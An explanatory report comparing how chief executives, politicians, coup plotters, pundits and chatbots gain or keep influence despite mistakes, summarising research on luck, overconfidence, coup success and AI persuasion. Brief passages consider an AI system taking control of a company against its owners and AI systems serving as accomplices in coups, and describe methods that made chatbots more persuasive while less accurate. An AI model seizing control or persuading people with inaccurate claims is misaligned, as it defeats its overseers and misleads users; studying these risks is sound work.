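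Unlike a temporary absence in hospital, a chief executive's death shows what happens when someone else takes over. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) studied 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices hardly changed on average over the four days around the news, but in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent. When the executive who died was a founder and among the oldest third, the price rose by 7 per cent on average.

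Investors seem to have judged these executives fairly well. Companies whose shares fell most were 8.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to fail within three years, while those whose shares rose most were 5.7 points less likely. The price changes also reflect transition costs and any difference in pay, but Jenter and colleagues found that neither explained much. Some companies had evidently kept a chief executive whom shareholders valued less than the likely replacement.

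### Why a good executive is hard to recognise

A chief executive can be important to a company without differing much from other chief executives. Similarly, every flight needs a pilot, but an airline's safety record may reveal very little about which of its pilots is best. Bennedsen and colleagues' results show that firms need someone in the post, which is compatible with Berry and Fowler's finding that it is hard to tell one chief executive from another.

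Even when executives differ in ability, a few years of results are a poor guide to which is better. Suppose ability accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance in return on assets and luck for 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between one year's luck and the next. In Quigley and Graffin's data, excluding the most extreme results, return on assets averages 4.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. An executive one standard deviation above average in ability would then add about 1.7 points a year, or $170 million at a company with $10 billion of assets. But if two executives each serve five years in comparable companies, the more able one will have the better record only about 64 per cent of the time.

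Berry and Fowler illustrate the problem with American football coaches, whose results are much clearer than a company's. Adam Walsh's 1945 season was the best first season of any coach in the National Football League. In simulations where all coaches were equally good, at least one coach matched or beat it 62 per cent of the time. No coach's record was distinguishable from luck until he had served five seasons, and many chief executives have left by then.

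### Acquisitions and overconfidence

Buying another company is often the largest bet a chief executive makes. The commonly repeated failure rate for acquisitions, 70 to 90 per cent, depends heavily on what counts as failure. The change in the buyer's share price when it announces the deal is a more consistent measure, but it reflects investors' expectations rather than the eventual outcome.

By this measure, the average deal does little harm, but some of the largest have been disastrous. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2004), in *Firm Size and the Gains from Acquisitions*, studied about 12,000 purchases by American companies between 1980 and 2001. The buyer's shares rose by 1.1 per cent on average, but its shareholders lost an average of $25 million, because the biggest buyers lost so much. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), the same researchers calculated that buyers' shareholders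 lost $240 billion from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. A small number of deals by very highly valued companies caused the loss, and without them shareholders would have gained. However, Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos (2017), in *Value Creation from M&As*, found that after 2009 deals worth at least $500 million raised the buyer's value on average.

A chief executive can keep the job for years after making a very expensive mistake. Jürgen Schrempp led Daimler-Benz's 1998 merger with the American carmaker Chrysler, a deal worth about $36 billion. He remained chief executive until the end of 2005, and in 2007 the combined company sold 80 per cent of Chrysler for $7.4 billion.

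Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, linked bad deals to overconfidence. Chief executives usually own many options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Much of their wealth already depends on the company, so they have good reason to use the options early and sell the shares. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they kept very profitable options until the last year before they expired. The odds that such an executive would make an acquisition in a given year were 65 per cent higher than for others. The buyer's shares fell by 0.9 per cent on average when an overconfident executive made an acquisition, compared with 0.12 per cent for other executives. The overconfident executives did not on average profit from waiting, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they kept their options because of inside information.

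Promotion can favour overconfident people even when nobody is looking for overconfidence. Suppose five cautious and five bold managers compete for the top job. The two groups have the same average results, but the bold managers' results vary twice as much because they take bigger risks. If the board promotes whoever has the best record, it will choose a bold manager nearly four times in five. Goel and Thakor (2008) develop a fuller model of such contests in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*. They argue that moderate overconfidence can also benefit shareholders, because it offsets a cautious executive's reluctance to take worthwhile risks.

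### How often poor results cost executives their jobs

Poor results increase a chief executive's risk of dismissal, but the size of the effect depends on the measure used. In Berry and Fowler's data, about 11 per cent of chief executives left each year. If operating return on assets was one standard deviation worse, the chance of leaving the following year rose by only 1.5 percentage points. At those rates, the expected time in office falls from about nine years to eight. For a football coach, winning one standard deviation fewer games raises the chance of leaving from 24 to 37 per cent, which would shorten the expected stay from about four years to less than three. Berry and Fowler suspect that the effect is larger for coaches because they have one clear objective.

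These figures include retirements and moves to other jobs, so they understate how often boards react to failure. Zeng, Lu and Berkman, in *Predicting forced CEO turnover using machine learning*, looked only at dismissals and found that measures of performance were among the strongest predictors. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated that between 38 and 55 per cent of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Chief executives therefore run a considerable risk of losing their jobs when the company does badly, but boards usually wait through several bad years before acting and never hear about most individual errors.

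Boards also dismiss chief executives for bad luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) found that forced departures were about twice as common when the rest of the industry was doing very badly as when it was doing very well. A board that judged only the executive's own contribution would ignore how the rest of the industry was doing.

### Pay and promotion for luck

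Executives are also paid more when their companies have good luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, looked at oil companies, whose profits depend on a world oil price that no single chief executive controls. Executives' pay rose about as much when profits rose because of the oil price as when they rose for other reasons. Companies with a large shareholder on the board rewarded luck less, which suggests that executives at the other companies had too much say over their own pay. Another explanation is that rival companies want to hire a lucky executive, so the board pays more to keep them.

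In *Hiring Lucky CEOs*, Amore and Schwenen (2022) followed executives who left their companies. They measured an executive's luck by estimating how much of the company's market value came from the oil price, economic growth and employment. A one-standard-deviation increase in luck made executives about 15 per cent more likely to move to a chief executive's job elsewhere, and those who moved earned about 26 per cent more in their new post.

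Companies that hired luckier executives did not get the performance they had paid for. Their profitability declined slightly after the change of leadership, while it gradually improved at companies that hired less lucky executives. Profitability had followed similar paths in the two groups before the change. The evidence comes from only 118 hires. The measure of luck also partly reflects the size and earlier value of the executive's old company, though Amore and Schwenen report that leaving those factors out hardly changes the results.

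Reputation can also raise a chief executive's pay without better company performance. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) compared chief executives who won awards from the business press with similar ones who did not. After the awards, the winners' pay rose, but their companies performed worse than those of the non-winners.

### What executives inherit

Chief executives can succeed despite making many mistakes, partly because other people catch those mistakes. A finance department checks the figures behind a proposal, lawyers read the contract, and managers who know the customers may quietly adapt an impractical instruction. NBER's *CEOs and Firm Performance* reports that meetings take up more than half of a typical chief executive's working time, which gives colleagues many chances to object. If an executive gets one decision in five wrong, but others correct nine out of ten of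 those errors before they do damage, only one decision in 50 harms the company.

Companies with fewer people are less protected from the loss of a chief executive. Jenter and colleagues found that when a chief executive died suddenly, share prices fell by 6.7 per cent on average in the smallest third of companies but rose by 1.6 per cent in the largest third. A large company can usually continue to make and sell its products while the board looks for a successor.

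The post also comes with authority that the executive did not have to build. Employees generally follow a chief executive's lawful instructions, banks process the company's payments and courts enforce its contracts. But before getting the job, most chief executives spend decades in positions where other people judge their work. In Sweden, they also score above average on ability tests.

If a board put an AI system in charge of a company, the system would have much of the same support as a human chief executive and might keep its position despite frequent errors. A system trying to take control against the owners' wishes could not rely on that support. Staff who correct a chief executive's mistakes can also refuse orders, and the courts that enforce a company's contracts can also remove anyone who has no authority to sign them.

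## Politicians and coup plotters: winning office and seizing it

A politician has to win over thousands or millions of voters, most of whom never see the politician's work up close, while a chief executive needs the approval of a small board. People can also take over a government by force, but a single failure may get them killed. Elections and coups can lead to the same office, but elections leave much more room for failure.

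### How able politicians are

Sweden has unusually good data on the ability of people who reach office, because for decades nearly all young men took tests for military service. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) links the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of the more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office from 1982 to 2010. Most men took the tests at 18 and had good reason to try hard, since better results led to better military postings.

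The written test covered problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical reasoning. The army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9, on which the middle fifth of men scored 5 and the top 4 per cent scored 9. Men who scored at least 5 also had an interview with a psychologist, who rated their potential as military leaders on a similar scale. The table shows averages for men in each group in 2011, except in the first row, which covers several election years.

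| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Unelected council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

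Politicians scored above average on the cognitive test, and those in more important offices scored higher, but they were not the most able people in the country. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament did better than about three quarters of men, and the average doctor did better than nearly nine in ten. Barak and Edelman cite these scores in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* to argue that societies don't choose their leaders mainly for intelligence.

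Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings to test whether politicians score well only because they come from privileged families. On the cognitive test, the gap between politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so most of the politicians' advantage was personal. Parties seem to be partly responsible for this advantage. In Sweden they decide the order of names on the ballot, which largely determines who gets a seat, and they tend to put more able candidates nearer the top.

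These results suggest that moderate ability helps a person reach high office and that exceptional ability isn't necessary. They don't measure how often politicians make the right decision, because the test consisted of problems with known answers and most of the men took it decades before they governed a town. The results also come from one country with strong parties, and they might be different where candidates can win a nomination through money or fame.

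### Whether voters punish error or bad luck

Voters who want to remove politicians with poor judgement have to distinguish the effects of a politician's decisions from the effects of events outside the politician's control. *Are Voters Rational?* (Wolfers, 2002) tested how well they do this, using elections for governor in American states. No governor controls the world price of oil, but a high price makes an oil-producing state richer. Voters in these states tended to re-elect their governor when the price rose and to vote the governor out when it fell. In states whose economies follow the national economy especially closely, governors likewise tended to win during national booms and lose during recessions.

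Voters did make some allowance for luck by comparing their state's economy with the rest of the country's. Their remaining mistake resembles that of the company boards that paid oil executives more when the oil price rose, but it may not be entirely a mistake. High oil prices bring a state extra tax revenue, and voters have reason to be grateful to a governor who spends it well.

Two better-known findings suggest that voters respond to events with no connection to government. In July 1916 sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey shore, and the summer resorts lost much of their business. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Blind Retrospection* (2002), estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in New Jersey's beach counties by about 3 percentage points when he stood for re-election that November. They concluded that people punish governments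 for hardship whether or not the government could have prevented it.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged this in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little evidence that attacks reduced the vote for the president's party. The New Jersey result also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the same election in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in a reply, but the evidence for it now comes mainly from one election in one state.

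The other finding is that a win by the local college football team in the ten days before an election raised the incumbent party's vote in the team's home county by about 1.6 percentage points (Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo, *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, 2010). Healy and his colleagues suggested that people in a good mood think better of whoever is in charge.

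Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes tested other predictions of that explanation in *College football, elections, and false-positive results in observational research* (2015). The effect should be largest where people care most about college football, but it was larger where they cared less. It should be weaker outside the team's home county, but it was just as strong elsewhere in the state. Professional football is more popular than college football, yet its results had no effect on elections. Fowler and Montagnes think the original researchers used good methods but got a false positive by chance. Healy and his colleagues disputed this conclusion.

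The evidence that voters reward economic luck is therefore more convincing than the evidence that they react to shark attacks and football results. Economic luck also matters more to a politician's career, because it affects a whole state and can last for years. When voters reward it, elections do a poor job of removing incompetent politicians. Suppose half of all new governors are incompetent, and that competent governors win re-election 65 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 50 per cent. Then 43 per cent of the governors who win a second term are incompetent, even though voters favour competence.

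### Leaders' deaths and economic growth

A weak filter would do little harm if leaders made little difference. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined whether they do, with a method much like the studies of chief executives who died suddenly. It looked at 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. If leaders made no difference, economic growth should not change unusually much after their deaths.

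Growth changed more than chance would explain, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Jones and Olken estimated that replacing a leader with one who is a standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. After ten years, national income would be about 16 per cent larger than otherwise.

The effect was strongest in autocracies, particularly where the leader faced few constraints. Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies, though with so few deaths to study, they could have missed a small one. A difference is still plausible, because a prime minister has to get a plan past a cabinet, a parliament and the courts, so a bad plan is less likely to go ahead than it would be under an autocrat.

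Because autocrats face few constraints, their mistakes can do a lot of damage, and they are also hard to remove from office. Voters can't remove them, so the main threat to their rule usually comes from people who already have a place in the government or the army.

### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of the government. The definition excludes popular revolutions, foreign invasions and plots that never led to action. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed by this rule because they lasted only three days. Powell and Thyne acknowledge that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it counts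 an attempt as successful even if the new ruler falls on the eighth day, having achieved little.

They found 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. *Coups and regimes* gives the totals from a later version of the same data. Colpus is a separate dataset that starts in 1946, and Telangana Today's *Madagascar's military power grab shows Africa's coup problem isn't restricted to Sahel* (2025) gives the Colpus totals up to October 2025. The largest list, the *Coup d'État Project* from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, covers 1945 to early 2026.

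| Data | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, to 2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, to 2024 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Colpus | 601 | 299 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

At least four more coups have been attempted since 2024. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, while attempts failed in Benin soon afterwards and in Niger on 29 August 2026. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added the Niger attempt to their list and say that substantial revisions will follow. Unless the revisions are very large, the success rate will stay close to half.

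An even chance of success doesn't mean that a typical officer with a grievance could overthrow a government half the time, because the people who attempted coups had chosen their moment. *Coups and regimes* records 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or roughly one attempt for every 25 country-years.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, uses this choice to explain why the rate is near one half. In his model, plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In a simple version, success brings a plotter a gain of *G*, failure brings a loss of *L*, and the chance of success is *p*. The attempt is worth making if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss from hanging equals the gain from ruling, plotters wait until their chance reaches one half. If failure meant only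 a comfortable exile, with a loss a quarter the size of the gain, they would act at 20 per cent, and more coups would fail.

On this account, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept more than how strong governments are. That would explain why the rate has stayed about the same while coups have become much rarer. The model assumes that plotters judge their chances fairly well. If they tend to be overconfident, as many chief executives are, they will act too early and fail more often than they expect.

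Success rates also varied widely between countries. Bolivia had the most attempts, 23, of which 11 succeeded. In Haiti 9 of 13 succeeded, while in Venezuela all 13 failed. If each attempt had an independent even chance, the probability of 13 straight failures would be about 1 in 8,000, so Venezuelan plotters almost certainly faced worse odds than Haitian ones. Attempts in the same country can fail for a shared reason, such as loyal commanders around the capital, just as many copies of a program can fail because of one fault.

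### Coups as coordination

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that superior numbers and weapons usually do not decide a coup. He studied attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and interviewed participants and bystanders in Ghana, which has had many. In his account, most officers are not committed to either the plotters or the government. They want to end up on the winning side and to avoid a war within the army. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, explains that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

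Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *s*. Joining a coup that fails would cost the officer *L*, perhaps a prison sentence or execution. Opposing a coup that succeeds would cost *M*, perhaps dismissal. The expected cost of joining is (1 − *s*)*L* and the expected cost of opposing is *sM*, so joining is safer if

*s* > *L*/(*L* + *M*).

If joining a failed coup is as bad for the officer as opposing a successful one, the officer should join whenever success looks more likely than failure. If it is four times as bad, the officer should join only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent.

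This calculation leaves out the officer's opinion of the government. A real officer's politics would have some influence, but less when the penalties are more severe. The choice depends on what the officer expects other officers to do, and they are all trying to work out the same thing. The coup succeeds if most commanders expect the others to join, because they then join too, and it fails if they stay loyal because they expect the others to. The same army, with the same weapons and grievances, can produce either result. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

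Plotters therefore try to make success look certain before it is, which Singh calls "making a fact". A review in War on the Rocks compares this to an old committee trick, in which members surround a hesitant colleague with their supporters and persuade him that everyone is about to vote their way.

This is one reason plotters so often seize the television or radio station. A commander who hears by phone that the army has changed sides won't know whether anyone else has heard. A broadcast reaches all the commanders at once, and each knows the others are listening. Game theorists call such information common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws heavily on earlier work about it.

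The Soviet coup of 1991 is Singh's main example outside Ghana. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They had tanks in the centre of Moscow and far more force than their opponents. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank and denounced them on camera. At their televised press conference, the hands of the man they had named acting president shook visibly. An officer waiting to see which side would win had good reason to keep waiting, and the coup collapsed within three days.

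Coup plotters can succeed despite many mistakes that nobody sees, such as misjudging the economy or having no plan for governing. A mistake in front of the people they are trying to convince is much more serious, because it changes what people expect one another to do.

The statistics fit Singh's account. Telangana Today reports that in the Colpus data, coups in which nobody threatens force succeed 85 per cent of the time, while those that kill more than 1,000 people succeed less than 40 per cent of the time. Senior officers are easier to believe than junior ones when they say the army has changed sides, and coups have the best chance when senior officers or government insiders launch them in the capital. They have the worst chance when junior officers launch them from elsewhere.

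A general also commands more troops than a lieutenant. Sutton (2016) raises this objection in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, and points out that Singh's statistical evidence depends on only two factors, the plotters' rank and the results of earlier coups. The figures on violence have a similar weakness, because bloodless coups may succeed when the plotters were strong from the start. If the whole army backs a coup, nobody will resist and nobody will need to shoot. Singh's interviews and case histories are better evidence for his account than the statistics, but they come mostly from one country.

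The attempt in Niger is consistent with both explanations. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the participants included junior officers and frontline soldiers. They fought forces loyal to the government across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry said it was back in control. They were too junior to make success look certain, and they apparently lacked the strength to win otherwise.

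### Failed plotters and defeated candidates

People who fail at a coup risk prison, exile or death. When German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the government in July 1944, their leader in Berlin, Claus von Stauffenberg, was executed by firing squad that night. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, a court sentenced 337 people to life in prison in a single trial. A failed coup also makes the next attempt harder, because a ruler who survives one will often dismiss suspect officers and gather more power.

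Some plotters do get another chance. Jerry Rawlings, a young air force officer, led a failed mutiny in Ghana in May 1979. He was on trial for it when other soldiers broke him out of prison in June, overthrew the government and made him head of state. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in February 1992. The authorities let him go on television to tell his allies to surrender, which made him famous. He left prison two years later and won the 1998 presidential election. Both men depended on other people to spare or free them. Their stories are also much better known than those of plotters who died or stayed in prison, which creates survivorship bias.

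A politician who loses an election usually loses only time, money and some pride. Salvador Allende lost Chile's presidential elections of 1952, 1958 and 1964, then won in 1970. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva also lost three presidential elections in Brazil before winning his first in 2002.

Suppose a candidate has a 20 per cent chance of winning each election and can run five times. If the results are independent, the chance of winning at least once is 67 per cent. A plotter who gets only one attempt would need a 67 per cent chance of success to do as well, which is higher than the historical average for coups. A candidate's results are never fully independent. Someone whose views most voters reject may lose all five times, and a party may refuse to nominate a loser again. But unlike many failed plotters, a defeated candidate can learn what went wrong and change it.

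Winning an election also has the advantage that officials, judges and soldiers generally accept the winner because they accept the rules. Someone who takes power by force has shown that the rules can be broken, and the people who helped may break them again. Telangana Today gives the example of Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar, whom an elite army unit helped to power in a coup in 2009 and removed in 2025. Elected presidents can be overthrown too, as Allende was by the Chilean army in 1973.

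General Abdourahamane Tchiani has stayed in power in Niger despite poor results. He seized power in 2023, saying that the elected president had failed to protect the country from jihadist groups. allAfrica reports that security then steadily got worse, and in 2026 attacks reached the capital. Tchiani had meanwhile dissolved the political parties and extended his rule to at least 2030, so voters could not remove him for failing to improve security. He also survived a challenge from soldiers, some of them from the region where the army had suffered some of its heaviest losses.

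### Plots that never become attempts

The success rate of one half covers only coups that were attempted. Many plots end earlier, while the plotters are still finding allies, agreeing on a plan and trying to keep it secret. The government may discover the plot and arrest everyone involved, or the plotters may lose their nerve. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out because they are hard to verify. While checking older lists of coups, they rejected 167 events in which nobody had openly challenged the ruler, most of them plots and rumours.

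The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies that the authorities stopped, in addition to its 880 coup attempts. Counting these conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54 to 41 per cent. The true rate per plot is probably lower still, since abandoned plots rarely appear in records. If there were two abandoned plots for every listed conspiracy, only 27 per cent of all plots would have succeeded.

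Some recorded plots never existed, which biases the record in the opposite direction. Powell and Thyne point out that rulers have a motive to invent or exaggerate plots to justify arresting their opponents. For this reason, the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015), which describes another list, separates plots from alleged plots. Nobody knows how many plots were invented or how many real ones stayed secret, so nobody can calculate an exact success rate per plot.

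A plot can end early because it is discovered or because the plotters abandon it. Discovery may be as fatal as a failed attempt, but plotters who abandon a plot that nobody has noticed lose almost nothing and can wait for a better moment. A patient plotter who is good at recognising bad odds may therefore survive several abandoned plans.

The arithmetic of long chains applies most directly to secrecy. Suppose each person whom the plotters approach has a 5 per cent chance of reporting them. The plot then has a 21 per cent chance of staying secret if they need to approach 30 people, and a 60 per cent chance if they need to approach only ten. Singh's account suggests that a small group can sometimes be enough because the plotters don't have to recruit most of the army in advance if they can convince it, on the day, that they have already won. But they still need some accomplices, any of whom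 might refuse or talk, which is why some researchers worry about coups in which AI systems would do the accomplices' work.

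## Pundits, chatbots and Truth Terminal: influence without accuracy

Commentators and chatbots may be able to change what people believe without being especially accurate. Coup plotters may be killed if they misjudge the army, but a television commentator who misjudges an election is usually back on air for the next one. Commentators need an audience, and audiences rarely check old forecasts. Few people check a chatbot's answers either.

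### Fame and accuracy among experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing experts' forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock could later score these numbers, which he could not have done with phrases such as "a real possibility".

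Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts did only slightly better than random guessing, according to a Nicholas Kristof column quoted by Marquette University Law School. Doctorates, long experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. Only fame consistently predicted accuracy, and the more famous experts did worse.

According to the Journal of Accountancy, Tetlock's explanation is that famous forecasters make more exaggerated forecasts. Producers may prefer guests who sound certain, or attention may make experts bolder, and we can't tell which from a correlation alone. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he advises experts who want media attention not to be diffident. He also recalls that before the 2016 American election the best political experts gave Hillary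 Clinton about a 70 per cent chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95 or 98 per cent.

One wrong forecast doesn't show who was better, but a long series would. Suppose the favourite wins 70 per cent of such elections. One forecaster gives the favourite a 70 per cent chance every time, and another says 95 per cent. Both pick the same winners, so they have the same hit rate. But the cautious forecaster has a Brier score (average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.21 and the bold one 0.27. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would do better than the bold forecaster, with a score of 0.25. A viewer who remembers only the picks can't tell that the bold forecaster is less accurate, and the bold forecaster sounds more expert.

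Competition between newspapers and broadcasters didn't weed out bad forecasters, contrary to the optimistic view Tetlock describes in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*. For a long time nobody knew this, because nobody was tracking forecasters' accuracy. A trader's mistakes leave her less money to stake the next day, even if nobody else hears about them, whereas a pundit suffers for mistakes only if somebody records them and the audience cares. Audiences may also want something other than forecasts. Tetlock thinks political experts are very good at asking useful questions and imagining possible futures, which is a reasonable basis for fame.

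### Overconfidence and status

Confidence also helps people who aren't on television. Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy tested this in six studies for *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012). In one of them, about 240 business students marked the items they recognised on a list of historical names, events and books. The researchers had invented some of the items, so students who marked many of those were overestimating their knowledge. At the end of the term, the students who had marked the most invented items had the highest status in their project groups.

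Other studies in the series suggested why. Overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer and seemed more relaxed, and their colleagues took this behaviour as a sign of ability. The inference was understandable, because confidence and ability often go together and in most group work nobody assesses each person's contribution.

In *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (2013), Kennedy, Anderson and Moore told group members how well each person had really performed. In three studies, the groups still had a positive view of the people who had overrated themselves.

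Other experiments found a penalty for confident mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors read testimony from two witnesses, one certain about everything and the other certain about the main events but unsure of a minor detail. Jurors at first found the more certain witness more believable, but after learning that both had got the detail wrong, they preferred the one who had been unsure.

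A later paper by Tenney, Moore, Anderson and others, *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), helps reconcile these results. Overconfident people made a better first impression whether they showed their confidence in words or only through tone and posture. Once participants saw how the overconfident people had performed, those who had stated their confidence in words fared worse than cautious people. Those who had shown it only through tone and posture still fared better than cautious people, because they had made no explicit claim that could be proved false.

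A chatbot that communicates in writing can express confidence only through words, so this evidence suggests that users will punish its overconfidence if they check its claims often enough to discover it.

### Experiments on political persuasion

AI systems can change people's opinions in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants in the treatment group rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue one side, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between this group's average agreement after the conversation and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

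Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent further in conversation than with a 200-word text.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared ways of making AI models more persuasive. They checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings closely matched professional fact-checkers'.

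| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | higher, among models with the same later training |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing each reply with a "reward model" | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
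| Training on earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | +0.4 | not reported |

The reward model was a second AI system, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person received the one the reward model scored highest. The table's figures for this method come from freely available models. The method raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to a leading company's models.

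The methods that worked best all made the models state more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions a model made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

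The false claims may not be what persuaded people. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use real information. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that a model trying to quickly produce many facts runs out of true ones, and that its listeners can't tell which are false.

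*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) supports this reading. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and a professional fact-checker who examined a sample of the model's claims found nearly all of them true. An AI system can therefore persuade people with accurate claims, although the British experiments show that it doesn't need to be very accurate to do so.

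The effects partly fade. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first experiment after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4. In the conspiracy study, the reduction in belief persisted for at least two months, perhaps because the participants had received detailed answers to their own reasons for believing.

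By 2026, research had moved from comparing AI with ordinary people to comparing it with professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI systems against random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts. The contests were in writing, where a model can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds and a debater cannot use voice or presence. The study did not test the advantages a politician has at a public meeting.

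Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and a rival campaign could use one too.

### Errors in chatbots' answers about the news

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics do so outside experiments, and the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. It can still influence them if they believe its answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that politics is one of the subjects.

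The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest study of how accurate such answers are. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

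That figure includes problems with sources as well as false statements. Missing or wrong attributions and other sourcing problems affected 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major errors of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini raised the total. In their full report, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with under 25 per cent for each of the other assistants. They concluded that the assistants were still not a reliable way to get news.

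People were using AI assistants for news anyway. The EBU cites a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which 7 per cent of online news readers, and 15 per cent of those under 25, got some of their news this way.

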